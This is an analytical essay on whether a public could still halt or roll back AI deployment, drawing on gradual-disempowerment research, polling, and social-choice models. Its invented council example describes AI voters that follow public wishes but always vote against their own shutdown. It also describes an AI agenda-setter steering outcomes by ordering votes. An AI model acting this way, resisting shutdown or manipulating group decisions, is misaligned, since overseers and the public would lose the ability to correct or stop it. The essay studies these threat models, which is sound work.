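# Could society still halt or reverse AI deployment if people collectively wanted to?

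## What the claim says and the background it needs

Gradual disempowerment is a possible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Much of the debate about it concerns how it might happen. A narrower question is whether a society partway through the process could still stop AI development, or take AI out of use, if people came to want that. It might be unable to, even if people still got their way about most other things.

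In a hypothetical country some years from now, customers find a chatbot's manner irritating, and the company changes it within a month. Parents want AI tutors to keep records of what they teach, and the legislature passes a law requiring it. Anyone who measured how often people got what they asked for would find that they usually did. Then a large part of the same public decides it wants AI removed entirely from hospitals, banks and ministries, and finds that no vote, boycott or protest achieves this.

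Local objections have already changed some outcomes. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects worth billions. But refusing a building permit in one county does not stop anyone from training a model, and the developer may well build in the next county.

### Gradual disempowerment

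The concept comes from *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that contrasts incremental change with the abrupt takeovers more common in AI safety discussions. Its starting point is that economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. Two kinds of influence keep them doing so. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting or buying one product rather than another. Implicit influence requires no intention. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, so both have had reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

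When AI can do people's work, they lose the implicit influence that came from being needed. Their explicit influence also weakens, because they have less to spend and less to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would see this happening and stop it. The change arrives in increments, many of them useful, so there may be no moment when the public recognises that it has lost something. Coordination is also difficult because the process weakens the tools people would use to coordinate. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts alter how people vote and buy. If the public tried to use the state to restrain the economy, the state might already depend on whatever was producing the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

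They call for measurement but concede that it will be difficult, because for many of these systems nobody has an external reference point for judging how well the system serves people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly complains that in the military case people might not detect subtle decreases in control before they have ceded authority, and that the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it.

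Critics have challenged the argument itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind treat technological progress as uninterrupted and leave out how society shapes it. That would be a serious omission here, since a halt is such an interruption. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers takeover rather than gradual change, but his point that showing AI systems gain power does not show that humans lose it, which needs a separate argument, applies to both. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that unless AI systems are misaligned (they pursue goals their makers did not intend), it is hard to see how the people running the leading states and AI companies would end up disempowered along with everyone else. If so, a few officials and executives might still be able to halt AI long after the public had lost that ability, and "society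 could stop AI" would then be false in the sense most people care about.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Whether people have influence over something depends on what would happen if they wanted something else. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no influence over the weather, because it would have rained anyway.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes this precise for one person who takes advice from one AI system. A measure of power, on this account, has to track "steering, not luck": the ability to make outcomes different, as opposed to how good the available outcomes already happen to be. Write F(x) for the set of futures that a person in situation x could bring about by one course of action or another. The person is at least as powerful in x as in x′ when

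F(x) ⊇ F(x′),

that is, when every future within reach from x′ is also within reach from x. Some situations do not rank. A wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can travel each have options that the other lacks.

Once another party is also acting on the outcome, "what the person could bring about" becomes ambiguous, and Oberman replaces it with what the person can guarantee:

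W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(x, ε; π, σ).

Here π is the person's plan, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and V is how well things go by the person's own standards. W is therefore the best result the person can guarantee whatever messages the adviser sends. Oberman proves that W never rises as ε grows, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. The result does not require the person's goals to change. In Oberman's illustration, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

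The theorem is about one person with one adviser, so it does not transfer to a society. The definitions are still useful because they define power as the range of things a person could secure, and what the person actually got may reveal very little about that range. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from much the same idea, treating human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals.

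Political philosophers reached this point without considering AI. In *Democracy as a Modally Demanding Value*, Southwood imagines a case of what he calls hands-off imperialism. A warlike polity, Pugnatia, occupies the peaceful Pacifistia and makes its own president Pacifistia's highest authority, but leaves the Pacifistians to govern themselves. Their laws may be just what they would have been without the occupation, yet something democratic is plainly missing. Southwood argues that democracy requires self-rule as well as self-governance, and that self-rule depends on what would happen if the Pacifistians wanted something their rulers would not allow, as well as on what actually happens.

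In everyday talk, "having a say" covers two different properties. Let w stand for what a public wants and f(w) for what happens as a result. Local responsiveness is how much f(w) changes when w moves slightly from its current value. Reachability concerns the whole range of f, and an outcome is reachable if some possible w, perhaps very far from the present one, would bring it about. A thermostat may respond to every half-degree change between 18 and 22 degrees but have no "off" setting, which makes it locally responsive while leaving "off" unreachable. A government may also ignore every opinion poll for a decade and still fall to a general strike, in which case its fall was reachable despite its lack of local responsiveness.

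Responsiveness also requires policy to move in the right direction when opinion changes. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, shows how this can fail, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's model of popular control, in which a government may choose any policy that breaks no norm accepted by every citizen. Suppose a government choosing among three policies prefers z to x and x to y. Both of two citizens accept a norm that rules out z, and the second citizen also accepts one that permits only y. The government picks x, which the second citizen finds unacceptable. She then drops both norms and adopts one that permits only x, so she now approves of the existing policy. But the two citizens no longer share a norm against z, so the government switches to z, which she still rejects. Her change of mind had the opposite effect from the one she wanted, yet a study that measured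 only whether policy changes when opinion changes would count it as influence.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, similarly define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. They add that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. A manager, for example, may give up scheduling but keep control of strategy. The worry about a halt is the reverse, that people will keep low-level control over prices, features and safety rules but lose the ability to revise the goal of having AI at all.

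### Halt and rollback

"Stopping AI" can mean a halt or a rollback. A halt means stopping the training of new AI systems or their release into new uses, while a rollback means withdrawing systems already in use. Either can happen without the other. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, the systems now running would go on answering questions and approving loans. A country could carry out a limited rollback by taking AI out of its courts and schools while its companies went on training new models.

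A halt would mainly affect developers and people who were about to adopt AI, whereas a rollback would take it away from people who have arranged their work around it, some of whom may have dismissed the staff who used to do the job. This is some reason to expect a rollback to become impossible earlier than a halt, but it isn't conclusive. For a government with authority over its own ministries but not over foreign laboratories, a halt could be impossible while a rollback within the ministries was still possible.

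### Why adoption figures do not settle it

Even if nine firms in ten ran on AI, that alone would not show that people had lost the power to do without it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains that if everyone has AI write all of their code, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many of them will feel that they can do more than before. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people with matches are better at lighting fires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the risk seriously, also grants that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment.

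Losing an AI assistant sometimes leaves people worse off than if they had never had it, and usage figures miss that as well. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and others in which some participants worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the trial on fractions, these participants went on to solve 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Counting users while the assistant was available would not have revealed this difference. The researchers found it by taking the assistant away, which directly tested, on a small scale, what happens when AI is withdrawn. But the trial tested individuals doing arithmetic over a short period, whereas a society facing a withdrawal would have time to retrain people, or might have forgotten how.

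User satisfaction is no better a guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for such harm. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users rated those with moderate or severe potential more favourably than the baseline. A company that followed its ratings would be responsive to its customers but might still give them more of these potentially harmful conversations. The study examined individuals within single conversations, however, so it does not directly show whether a public could make a company withdraw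 the product.

For some purposes, there are better indicators than adoption figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, checking whether they can predict what a system will do, and sending human overseers cases they ought to flag, to see whether they merely rubber-stamp the system's decisions. Failing that last test would reveal a loss of human oversight that adoption figures don't measure. But a ministry whose overseers pass it might still be unable to run for a week without the system.

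### The claim, and what would refute it

The claim can now be put in two parts. In a given society at a given time:

- local responsiveness is high, so that outcomes concerning AI follow ordinary preference variation, meaning changes in what people want of the size one sees between elections, markets or opinion polls;
- no halt is reachable, so that no collective wish the society could form would bring one about.

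A collective wish here means that a specified share of the population wants a particular outcome, for a specified time, and would accept specified sacrifices to get it. The answer depends heavily on whether that share must be a majority, a supermajority or everyone. A parallel claim replaces "halt" with "rollback", and someone could reasonably accept one claim and reject the other.

Evidence that ordinary shifts in opinion don't change AI products and rules, or change them in the wrong direction as in Ingham's example, would refute the claim of high local responsiveness. But the situation would then be worse, because people would have lost their everyday influence too, which is closer to the full condition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

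The claim that no halt is reachable is universal, so a single counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would need to include a wish that society could really form and a working route from that wish to a halt. The clearest one would be a halt that happened because people wanted it. The absence of a halt is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it could mean either that a halt is impossible or that most people don't want one. Data centre protests are good evidence that local wishes have effects, but they don't show which explanation is right, because they leave open what would happen if the wish were national and concerned AI itself.

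The claim needs a date. It may mean that a halt is already out of reach, or that a halt is possible today but will stop being possible at some later stage of adoption, when fewer institutions can function without AI and human labour gives people less leverage. The argument about implicit influence supports the later version far better than the present one, since most economies still need human workers. A successful halt this year would refute the claim about today but not the claim about a more dependent society. It is a further claim that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A society that could not stop AI this year might still be able to rebuild that capacity over the next ten years.

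## Stating which wish and which halt are being assessed

Two people can agree on all the facts and still argue about whether society could stop AI, because they have different scenarios in mind. One might be picturing 51% of Americans asking for a six-month pause in training, while the other pictures 90% of Europeans wanting AI permanently removed from every office. Anyone assessing the claim must first specify which population wants the halt, what share of it does, what would stop, and for how long.

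Whether society could halt or reverse AI deployment depends partly on who wants it to. It might be the voters of one country, the users of one product or all of humanity, and these groups have very different tools. Voters can replace a legislature and users can cancel a subscription, but humanity as a whole has no institution through which to act. The assessment also needs to specify what outcome people want, what they would give up for it, how long the halt should last, and how long people will go on wanting it. A legislature may take a year or more to pass a law, so public alarm that fades in a month can have no effect even in a country where a halt is possible.

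That leaves the share of the group that holds the wish. With the other blanks filled in, there will usually be some smallest share at which the outcome happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would halt AI training for two years once 70% of its voters firmly wanted it. At 48% support no halt happens, yet a halt is reachable, because another 22 points would bring it about. If even 100% were not enough, it would be out of reach for that group. Someone who sees 48% support and no halt has learned only that the threshold is higher than 48%. (This assumes that extra support never backfires, which Ingham's example shows is not guaranteed, and that every supporter counts equally, which is rarely true.)

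### Five outcomes, from mild to severe

"Stopping AI" can refer to at least five outcomes:

1. Slower development. Developers keep training and releasing more capable systems, at a lower pace.
2. No new frontier training. Nobody trains a system more capable than the best that exist today, though existing systems may spread.
3. No new deployment. Systems already in use stay, but nobody puts AI to a new use.
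4. Withdrawal from one sector, such as courts or schools.
5. Full rollback. People take AI out of use everywhere.

Only the second and third are halts. The fourth and fifth are rollbacks. Slower development is neither, which is important when reading opinion polls.

The order roughly follows how much each outcome would disrupt people's present lives. It isn't a strict scale, but some outcomes include others. A lasting full rollback includes withdrawal from every sector, so a country that could not get AI out of its courts could not manage a full rollback either. Similarly, ending frontier training is an extreme case of slowing development, so if a public cannot slow development with a given sacrifice, it cannot end frontier training with that sacrifice either. We can infer much less about a halt from success or failure with a rollback, since a country can manage either without the other.

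Real proposals often fall between the steps. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Such a ban would rule out one kind of system and might leave a lot of frontier training legal.

Each outcome also needs clear boundaries. "Frontier" needs a measurable definition, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run. "AI" needs a definition too, since a rollback that covered spam filters and card-fraud detection would be much larger than one that covered only chatbots.

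### The blanks filled in for two cases

Both of these cases are invented.

| | A training pause | A full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Who wishes | Voters in the United States | Adults in a mid-sized European country with no frontier developer |
| Share | 55% | 85% |
| Outcome | No new frontier training by companies under US law | Full rollback within the country |
| Price they accept | Later medical and scientific benefits, and the risk that foreign developers catch up | Slower services, higher taxes and years of retraining |
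| Length of the halt or rollback | Two years | Permanent |
| How long the wish must last | Through one congressional election | Through the worst years of the transition |
| Starting | 2027 | 2040 |

In the first case, a small number of companies do the training, so one law might be enough, and the public would give up only benefits it has never had. But 55% is a thin majority, and the companies have strong reasons to fight the law. The European country has overwhelming agreement, but thousands of organisations would have to change how they work, and people would lose services they use every day. Its rollback could also fail, however large the majority, because nobody remembers how to run a hospital without the systems.

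Someone could therefore expect the American pause to succeed and the European withdrawal to fail, or the reverse, without inconsistency. Failure in one case would also be weak evidence about another. If 55% of American voters could not get a pause in 2027, 85% of them might still be able to.

Small changes in wording also matter. The American outcome covers "companies under US law". If it covered training "on US soil" instead, a company could comply by moving its training to a data centre abroad, so the public could get what it asked for without a halt.

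### Whether the problem is old

The public may be unable to stop AI for reasons that have little to do with AI. David Manheim raised this possibility in a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He complained that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people have now, and that writers on the subject don't define that control.

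In the most demanding version of control, anything that humanity unanimously chooses will happen. Manheim thought this overstated, so he considered a weaker version, in which most citizens of a liberal democracy want a particular company to switch off a data centre and stop running a given AI model. They cannot reliably make that happen because of legal protections and procedures. Manheim thought that even a supermajority probably couldn't do it reliably, and certainly couldn't do it quickly. If so, critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reasonably point out that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold a great deal of power, and that AI has so far had little to do with either.

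The example is more demanding than a halt, though, because it concerns one named company and requires results that are both reliable and quick. Constitution writers often want to protect a firm from a majority that would like to shut it down tomorrow. A halt could come through a general law that applied to every developer and took two years to pass.

Another commenter replied that if a supermajority of voters cares a lot about something, members of Congress have a reason to vote for it, and Congress can probably pass a law. The president would probably agree, and the law might pass even if not. A supermajority that left out everyone with power would fail, but on this view its failure would show that power is unevenly divided among humans, which is different from humans collectively losing it. The response was that leaders often do not want what the public wants, partly because of that imbalance,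 and that it is still a serious complaint if most humans have already lost control.

American opinion on data centres offers a rough check on whether leaders share the public's view. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults on 9–13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 66% opposed building new data centres in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. President Trump strongly supports building them, so he disagrees with about two-thirds of the public, a situation the reply assumed would be unusual. His own supporters may partly explain this, since 53% of "MAGA Republicans" favoured new data centres, compared with 30% of all adults. The poll doesn't test Manheim's example itself, because a person can oppose a new data centre and still want the existing ones to keep running.

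Bales's term "disenfranchisement" separates the two complaints in this exchange. It means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world run according to "the dictatorial whims of a single human" does not meet that definition, because a human is still deciding. If only the president could stop AI, the American public would have lost something important, but humanity would not be disenfranchised.

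This contrast is easier to apply in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever anyone else does. The complaint about the public is that every decisive coalition for a halt includes a few officials or executives whom the public cannot sway, while the complaint about humanity is that no group of humans is decisive. Manheim's data centre is evidence for the first complaint and has no bearing on the second.

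David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objected to Manheim on different grounds. He thought it was wrong to say that AI had contributed little over the last couple of years, and wrong about the longer past too if one counts earlier technologies that process information and model people in ways that help turn money into influence. His later examples were algorithmic trading and marketing. Manheim answered that such a trend was a couple of decades old at most, and Krueger roughly agreed. Krueger said he saw gradual disempowerment as the continuation of a historical trend, while David Duvenaud, another co-author, would stress that things change once humans become redundant.

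Krueger's and Duvenaud's views lead to different expectations. If the trend is continuous, the public's ability to stop any large industry should already be shrinking gradually, and past attempts to stop other technologies are a fair guide to AI. If people lose leverage by becoming redundant, they may keep much of it while employers need workers and states need taxpayers, then lose it fairly quickly. In that case, past successes in stopping technologies would be falsely reassuring.

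Manheim's observation is compatible with both views. It also fits the argument in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* that poor collective judgement and institutions unable to fix problems came before dependence on AI, and will make that dependence take hold faster and be harder to reverse. To isolate AI's own contribution, one would have to compare the public's power over AI with its power over another industry of similar size and legal protection.

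### What a group could do if it wanted to

Manheim's unanimous version resembles a natural definition of group power, on which a group can bring about any outcome that would follow if all its members wanted it. This definition explains how people with no power individually can have a lot of it together. For example, ten passers-by can lift a car off a cyclist if they all want to, even though none of them could do it alone.

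For a large group, however, the definition attributes power too easily. "All members" of a society includes its engineers, company directors, police officers and soldiers. If every one of them wanted the data centres off, the data centres would go off, unless nobody knew how to do it or the AI systems could prevent it. By the same reasoning, the subjects of every tyrant have had the power to remove him, since a tyrant whom nobody obeys is harmless. That is true but of little use to the subjects. People who worry about a halt mostly worry about the case where a large part of society wants one and another part doesn't, which a definition based on unanimity doesn't cover.

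Even unanimity may not be enough if people do not know about it. Ten data centre operators might each want all ten centres off, yet each might keep his running because he expects the other nine to keep theirs running. A full description of a collective wish should therefore include whether the people who share it know that they do.

A different objection applies to individuals as much as to groups. A man who is terrified of open water stands on a riverbank. He swims well enough to cross, but his terror prevents him from ever wanting to. It therefore seems wrong to say that he can cross, even though he would if he wanted to.

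A society could be in the same position. Perhaps everyone in it grew up with AI doctors and tutors and cannot take seriously the idea of living without them. Or perhaps AI systems choose most of what people read, and people never see the case for a halt. Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people prefer and believe. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

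The claim assessed here therefore concerns wishes that a society *could form*. A halt can be impossible because people would fail to achieve it even if they collectively wanted it, or because they could never collectively come to want it.

A narrow enough reading of "could form" would make every unpopular policy impossible. Few people want to ban bicycles, but that doesn't show that anything prevents them from wanting to. People who have heard the arguments for halting AI, have some idea of life without it and still prefer to keep it are not like the man on the riverbank. It would be more worrying if they never came across the arguments, or if their views stayed fixed whatever AI systems did.

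There is little sign of such a block today. In several countries, about half of adults choose a pause when pollsters offer them one. In the October poll, 62% of Americans also saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

### Unable or unwilling to pay

People often say "we can't" when they mean that they won't accept the consequences. A government might say that it can't take AI out of its tax office when it could, if taxpayers accepted a six-month wait for refunds.

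One way to tell whether people are unwilling or unable to halt AI deployment is to ask whether a halt would happen if they accepted greater sacrifices and nothing else changed. If some level of sacrifice would bring about a halt, it is reachable, and people who do without it are unwilling to go that far. If no sacrifice would be enough, perhaps because the developer is in a country beyond the reach of any law they could pass, they are unable. The distinction matters because a frightening accident could make people willing overnight to accept sacrifices they had always refused, but it would not give them a legal power or technical skill they lacked.

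The distinction between unable and unwilling becomes less useful in extreme cases. If a rollback would cut off a city's water for a month, the residents could in some sense choose it, but calling them merely unwilling would be perverse. In such cases it is better to state what the rollback would do than to argue over which word applies.

It also matters who would bear the losses from a halt. Suppose 80% of a population would accept the losses, but only a few people have the power to order a halt, and they refuse because they would lose their fortunes. "Society is unwilling" would then be a poor description, because most people would be willing to halt but unable to overrule those few.

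### What people say they want

Pollsters have asked about several versions of the wish, and the results depend a lot on which one they offered.

The mildest wish is a judgement about speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. People who give this answer have not asked anyone to act. At most they favour slower development, which is the first of the five outcomes and not a halt.

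A YouGov poll for CBS News is more directly relevant to a halt. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but very few thought it should stop completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most believed the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China, and respondents also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* finds a similar preference in a nine-country survey, where the public wanted rules rather than bans.

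Support for something like a halt looks much higher in a Public First poll for Politico from 13–15 September. It surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. Between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6% and 39.8% chose to continue, according to IrtaFax (2026). For the United States, The Blaze reports 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who did not know.

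The American figures add up to 101% with rounding, which leaves no room for a third option such as "slow down". Anyone who wanted to slow development without stopping it had to pick one of the two answers or say they didn't know, so some of the 48% might have chosen slowing if Public First had offered it. A pause is also temporary, while "stopped completely" sounds permanent. These differences could account for much of the gap between the two polls, so it would be a mistake to cite the Politico figure as the share of people who want AI stopped.

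Calling the result a majority, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 did, would also be a mistake. Only the United Kingdom was above 50%, and by less than the 2.2-point margin of error. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on the same poll, correctly describes the result as a plurality. If a halt requires majority support, these figures don't establish that any of the six countries had it, even for a pause.

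Public First did ask about one sacrifice, falling behind other countries. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% would accept this if it made AI development safer, according to Digi24. The French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing to fall behind and 40.2% unwilling, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. Half of French men were unwilling, compared with 31% of French women. Nearly half of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 also said their country should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. So in some places, a good part of the support for slowing AI may disappear once people have to give something up for it. Falling behind is also rather abstract, and people may accept it more readily than a higher bill or a longer wait to see a doctor.

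The wish for slower AI development dates back to at least 2023. In July of that year, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The polls asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that support had fallen. Both polls predate the alarm of September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace.

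Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, expects the concern to fade as more people gain experience with AI. According to Digi24, he said the Politico poll fits the usual pattern of a technology panic, with few harms now and a lot of fear about the future. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. The October poll gives him some support, because 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. However, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. If younger people use AI more, as seems likely, their experience with it is not reducing their concern.

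A wish can be widespread without being strong. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, which GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That was more than chose immigration, but still a minority. American voters who care most about AI may also struggle to find a party to vote for, since 49% of adults in the October poll trusted neither party to handle it.

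The absence of a general halt so far is therefore only weak evidence that a halt is unreachable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a year passing without a halt is 100% if a halt is unreachable, and 98% if it is reachable but few people want one. A year without a halt is then only 1.02 times as likely if a halt is unreachable, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The evidence would be much stronger if 80% of the public had firmly wanted a halt for five years and had accepted the losses it would bring. If a halt was reachable, the chance of still not getting one might then be only 10%, and its absence would be ten times as likely if it was unreachable. Nobody has been able to observe this second case because no public has wanted a halt that firmly for that long.

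Slower development is a harder case for those who think the public is still in charge. For about three years, majorities of Americans have said that they want it or that AI is moving too fast, and developers have kept releasing more capable systems. This is evidence that majority opinion does not control the pace of AI, but it is weak evidence, because most of those majorities never had to say what they would give up for slower development, and many of their members probably had other priorities when they voted. But if a committed majority could not get even slower development, it could not end frontier training either without giving up more.

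A more useful poll would describe a particular halt, such as a five-year ban on training runs above a stated size. It would include a drawback that respondents would notice in their own lives, and ask whether they would change their vote to get the halt. The pollster would then need to ask the same people the same questions a year later.

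## How everyday responsiveness can coexist with an unreachable halt

A government and companies that had followed public opinion on everything else for years might still not follow a firm majority that was ready to give something up for a halt. Whether they would depends on how the country turns opinion into decisions, which even a perfect poll of people's wishes doesn't measure. In some simple arrangements, ordinary wishes always succeed and a wish for a halt always fails. These arrangements show that responsiveness on other issues is logically compatible with an unreachable halt, and what would have to be true of a society for both to hold there. They don't show that any real society works this way.

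### Who can settle a vote

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. They describe decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter alone. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

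On their account, AI can reduce human agency by three routes. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions (a narrower meaning than Bales gives the word). In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so become members of the decisive groups. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

An invented example shows how AI enfranchisement could put a halt out of reach. A council has nine votes, and a motion needs five to pass. If people hold all nine, any five of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. The council then hands its votes to AI systems one at a time.

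| Votes held by AI | Votes held by humans | Minimal coalitions with only human members | Average number of humans in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 126 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The AI systems find out what most of the public wants and vote for it, except that they always vote against their own shutdown. Once they hold five votes, ordinary decisions follow public opinion perfectly. If the public wants longer library hours, it gets them, and if it changes its mind, the hours go back. The council may even be more responsive than before, since human members sometimes voted on their own opinions instead. But a motion to shut down the AI systems will lose 5–4 even if all four human members and the whole public support it. If the AI systems held only four votes, five unanimous humans would win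 5–4.

A single vote therefore separates a reachable halt from an unreachable one, and nothing in the council's ordinary decisions shows the change. The average number of humans in a minimal coalition doesn't show it either, because it falls by the same amount at every step. The number of all-human coalitions is much more informative, because it falls from 126 to 56 when the first vote changes hands, while the public could still get a halt easily. This supports measuring who belongs to the coalitions, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, provided that people check whether any coalition is entirely human and don't rely on averages.

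A halt can also be reachable but unlikely. With four AI votes against the halt, one human dissenter can defeat it. If each of the five humans independently has a 90% chance of supporting the halt, all five will support it only 59% of the time. A council of nine humans with the same leanings would pass it about 99.9% of the time.

The result depends on the AI systems making an exception for their own shutdown. If they copied public opinion on that subject too, the public could get its halt even with AI systems holding all nine votes. The exception could arise without any desire to survive, for example if a supplier configured the systems to reject anything that interrupts essential services, without thinking about shutdown motions. But nothing in the model is a reason to expect the exception, so anyone who applies the model to a real institution has to argue separately that the exception exists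 there.

The council also shows that responsiveness can be less secure than it looks. The public gets its library hours because the AI systems copy its opinion, and the humans on the council couldn't guarantee those hours if the systems stopped doing so. Oberman measures power by what people can guarantee, and by that measure the council's humans have lost their power over libraries as well. They are much like Southwood's Pacifistians, who make their own laws for as long as Pugnatia lets them.

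Whether people can halt AI systems also depends on what happens when nobody gives an order. Suppose the systems' authority expired every year unless six of the nine votes renewed it. A halt would then be the default, so with the same voters as before, four humans could bring it about by refusing to renew, even though they could never pass a motion to shut the systems down.

### How close the council is to the end state

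Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of this process, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Any group that could decide anything would have to include every member of that coalition. The members don't have to be AI systems and could be, for example, five generals. The definition therefore describes extreme concentration of power, and whether humanity has lost control or only most humans have depends on who the members are.

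The council with five AI votes seems far from this end state, because 126 different groups of five could still pass a motion. If so, a society could lose the ability to halt AI long before it reached the end state, so being far from it would not show that a halt was still possible.

However, counting votes may overstate the number of possible coalitions. Suppose the five AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike. Four humans and one AI member have enough votes to decide, but that coalition can never form, because the other four copies would join it too. If we count independent decision-makers instead of votes, the model alone is the only minimal coalition, and the council has already reached the end state. With one fewer copy and one more human, there would be six minimal coalitions instead of one: the model with any one of the five humans, or all five humans without it. Anyone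 using these measures therefore needs to know whether the AI members can really disagree with one another.

### Keeping a halt off the ballot

An AI system can control the agenda without holding any votes. Suppose humans hold all nine votes again, but an AI system prepares the list of motions. If the list never includes a shutdown, the council never votes for one, even though every minimal coalition consists only of humans. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible" because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

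That seems right for an obscure option, such as an alternative supplier for a hospital's scheduling software, but less plausible for a halt, which pollsters and senators already discuss in public. A councillor who had heard of a halt could propose it herself, so leaving it off the list keeps it from a vote only if members can't add their own motions.

A system that puts every option to a vote can still influence the result through the order of the votes. Suppose that the nine human members have these (invented) preferences:

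| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supporters | Carry on | Phased halt | Immediate halt |
| 3 gradualists | Phased halt | Immediate halt | Carry on |
| 3 hardliners | Immediate halt | Carry on | Phased halt |

The hardliners dislike a phased halt because they think it would give cheats time to get ahead. Six of the nine members, the gradualists and the hardliners, prefer an immediate halt to carrying on. But the system schedules a vote between the two kinds of halt, then one between the winner and carrying on. The phased halt beats the immediate one 6–3, then carrying on beats the phased halt 6–3. If the system had put carrying on against the phased halt first, carrying on would have won that vote and then lost 6–3 to an immediate halt.

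This works only because the members vote at each stage for the option they like better, without looking ahead. If the gradualists saw where the schedule was leading, they could vote for an immediate halt at the start and get their second choice instead of their last. The opponents of carrying on must also disagree about what they want instead. If five members had all put the same halt first, it would have won in any order. So a public that agrees on one version of a halt is harder to steer than one that agrees only that something should stop.

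### When reversal gets harder as AI spreads

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. AI systems would be in control and might not hand power back, which the council example captures. People might also have lost the skills to take over, and AI systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex to remove. Counting votes doesn't capture these last two obstacles, because a council can pass a motion that nobody can carry out.

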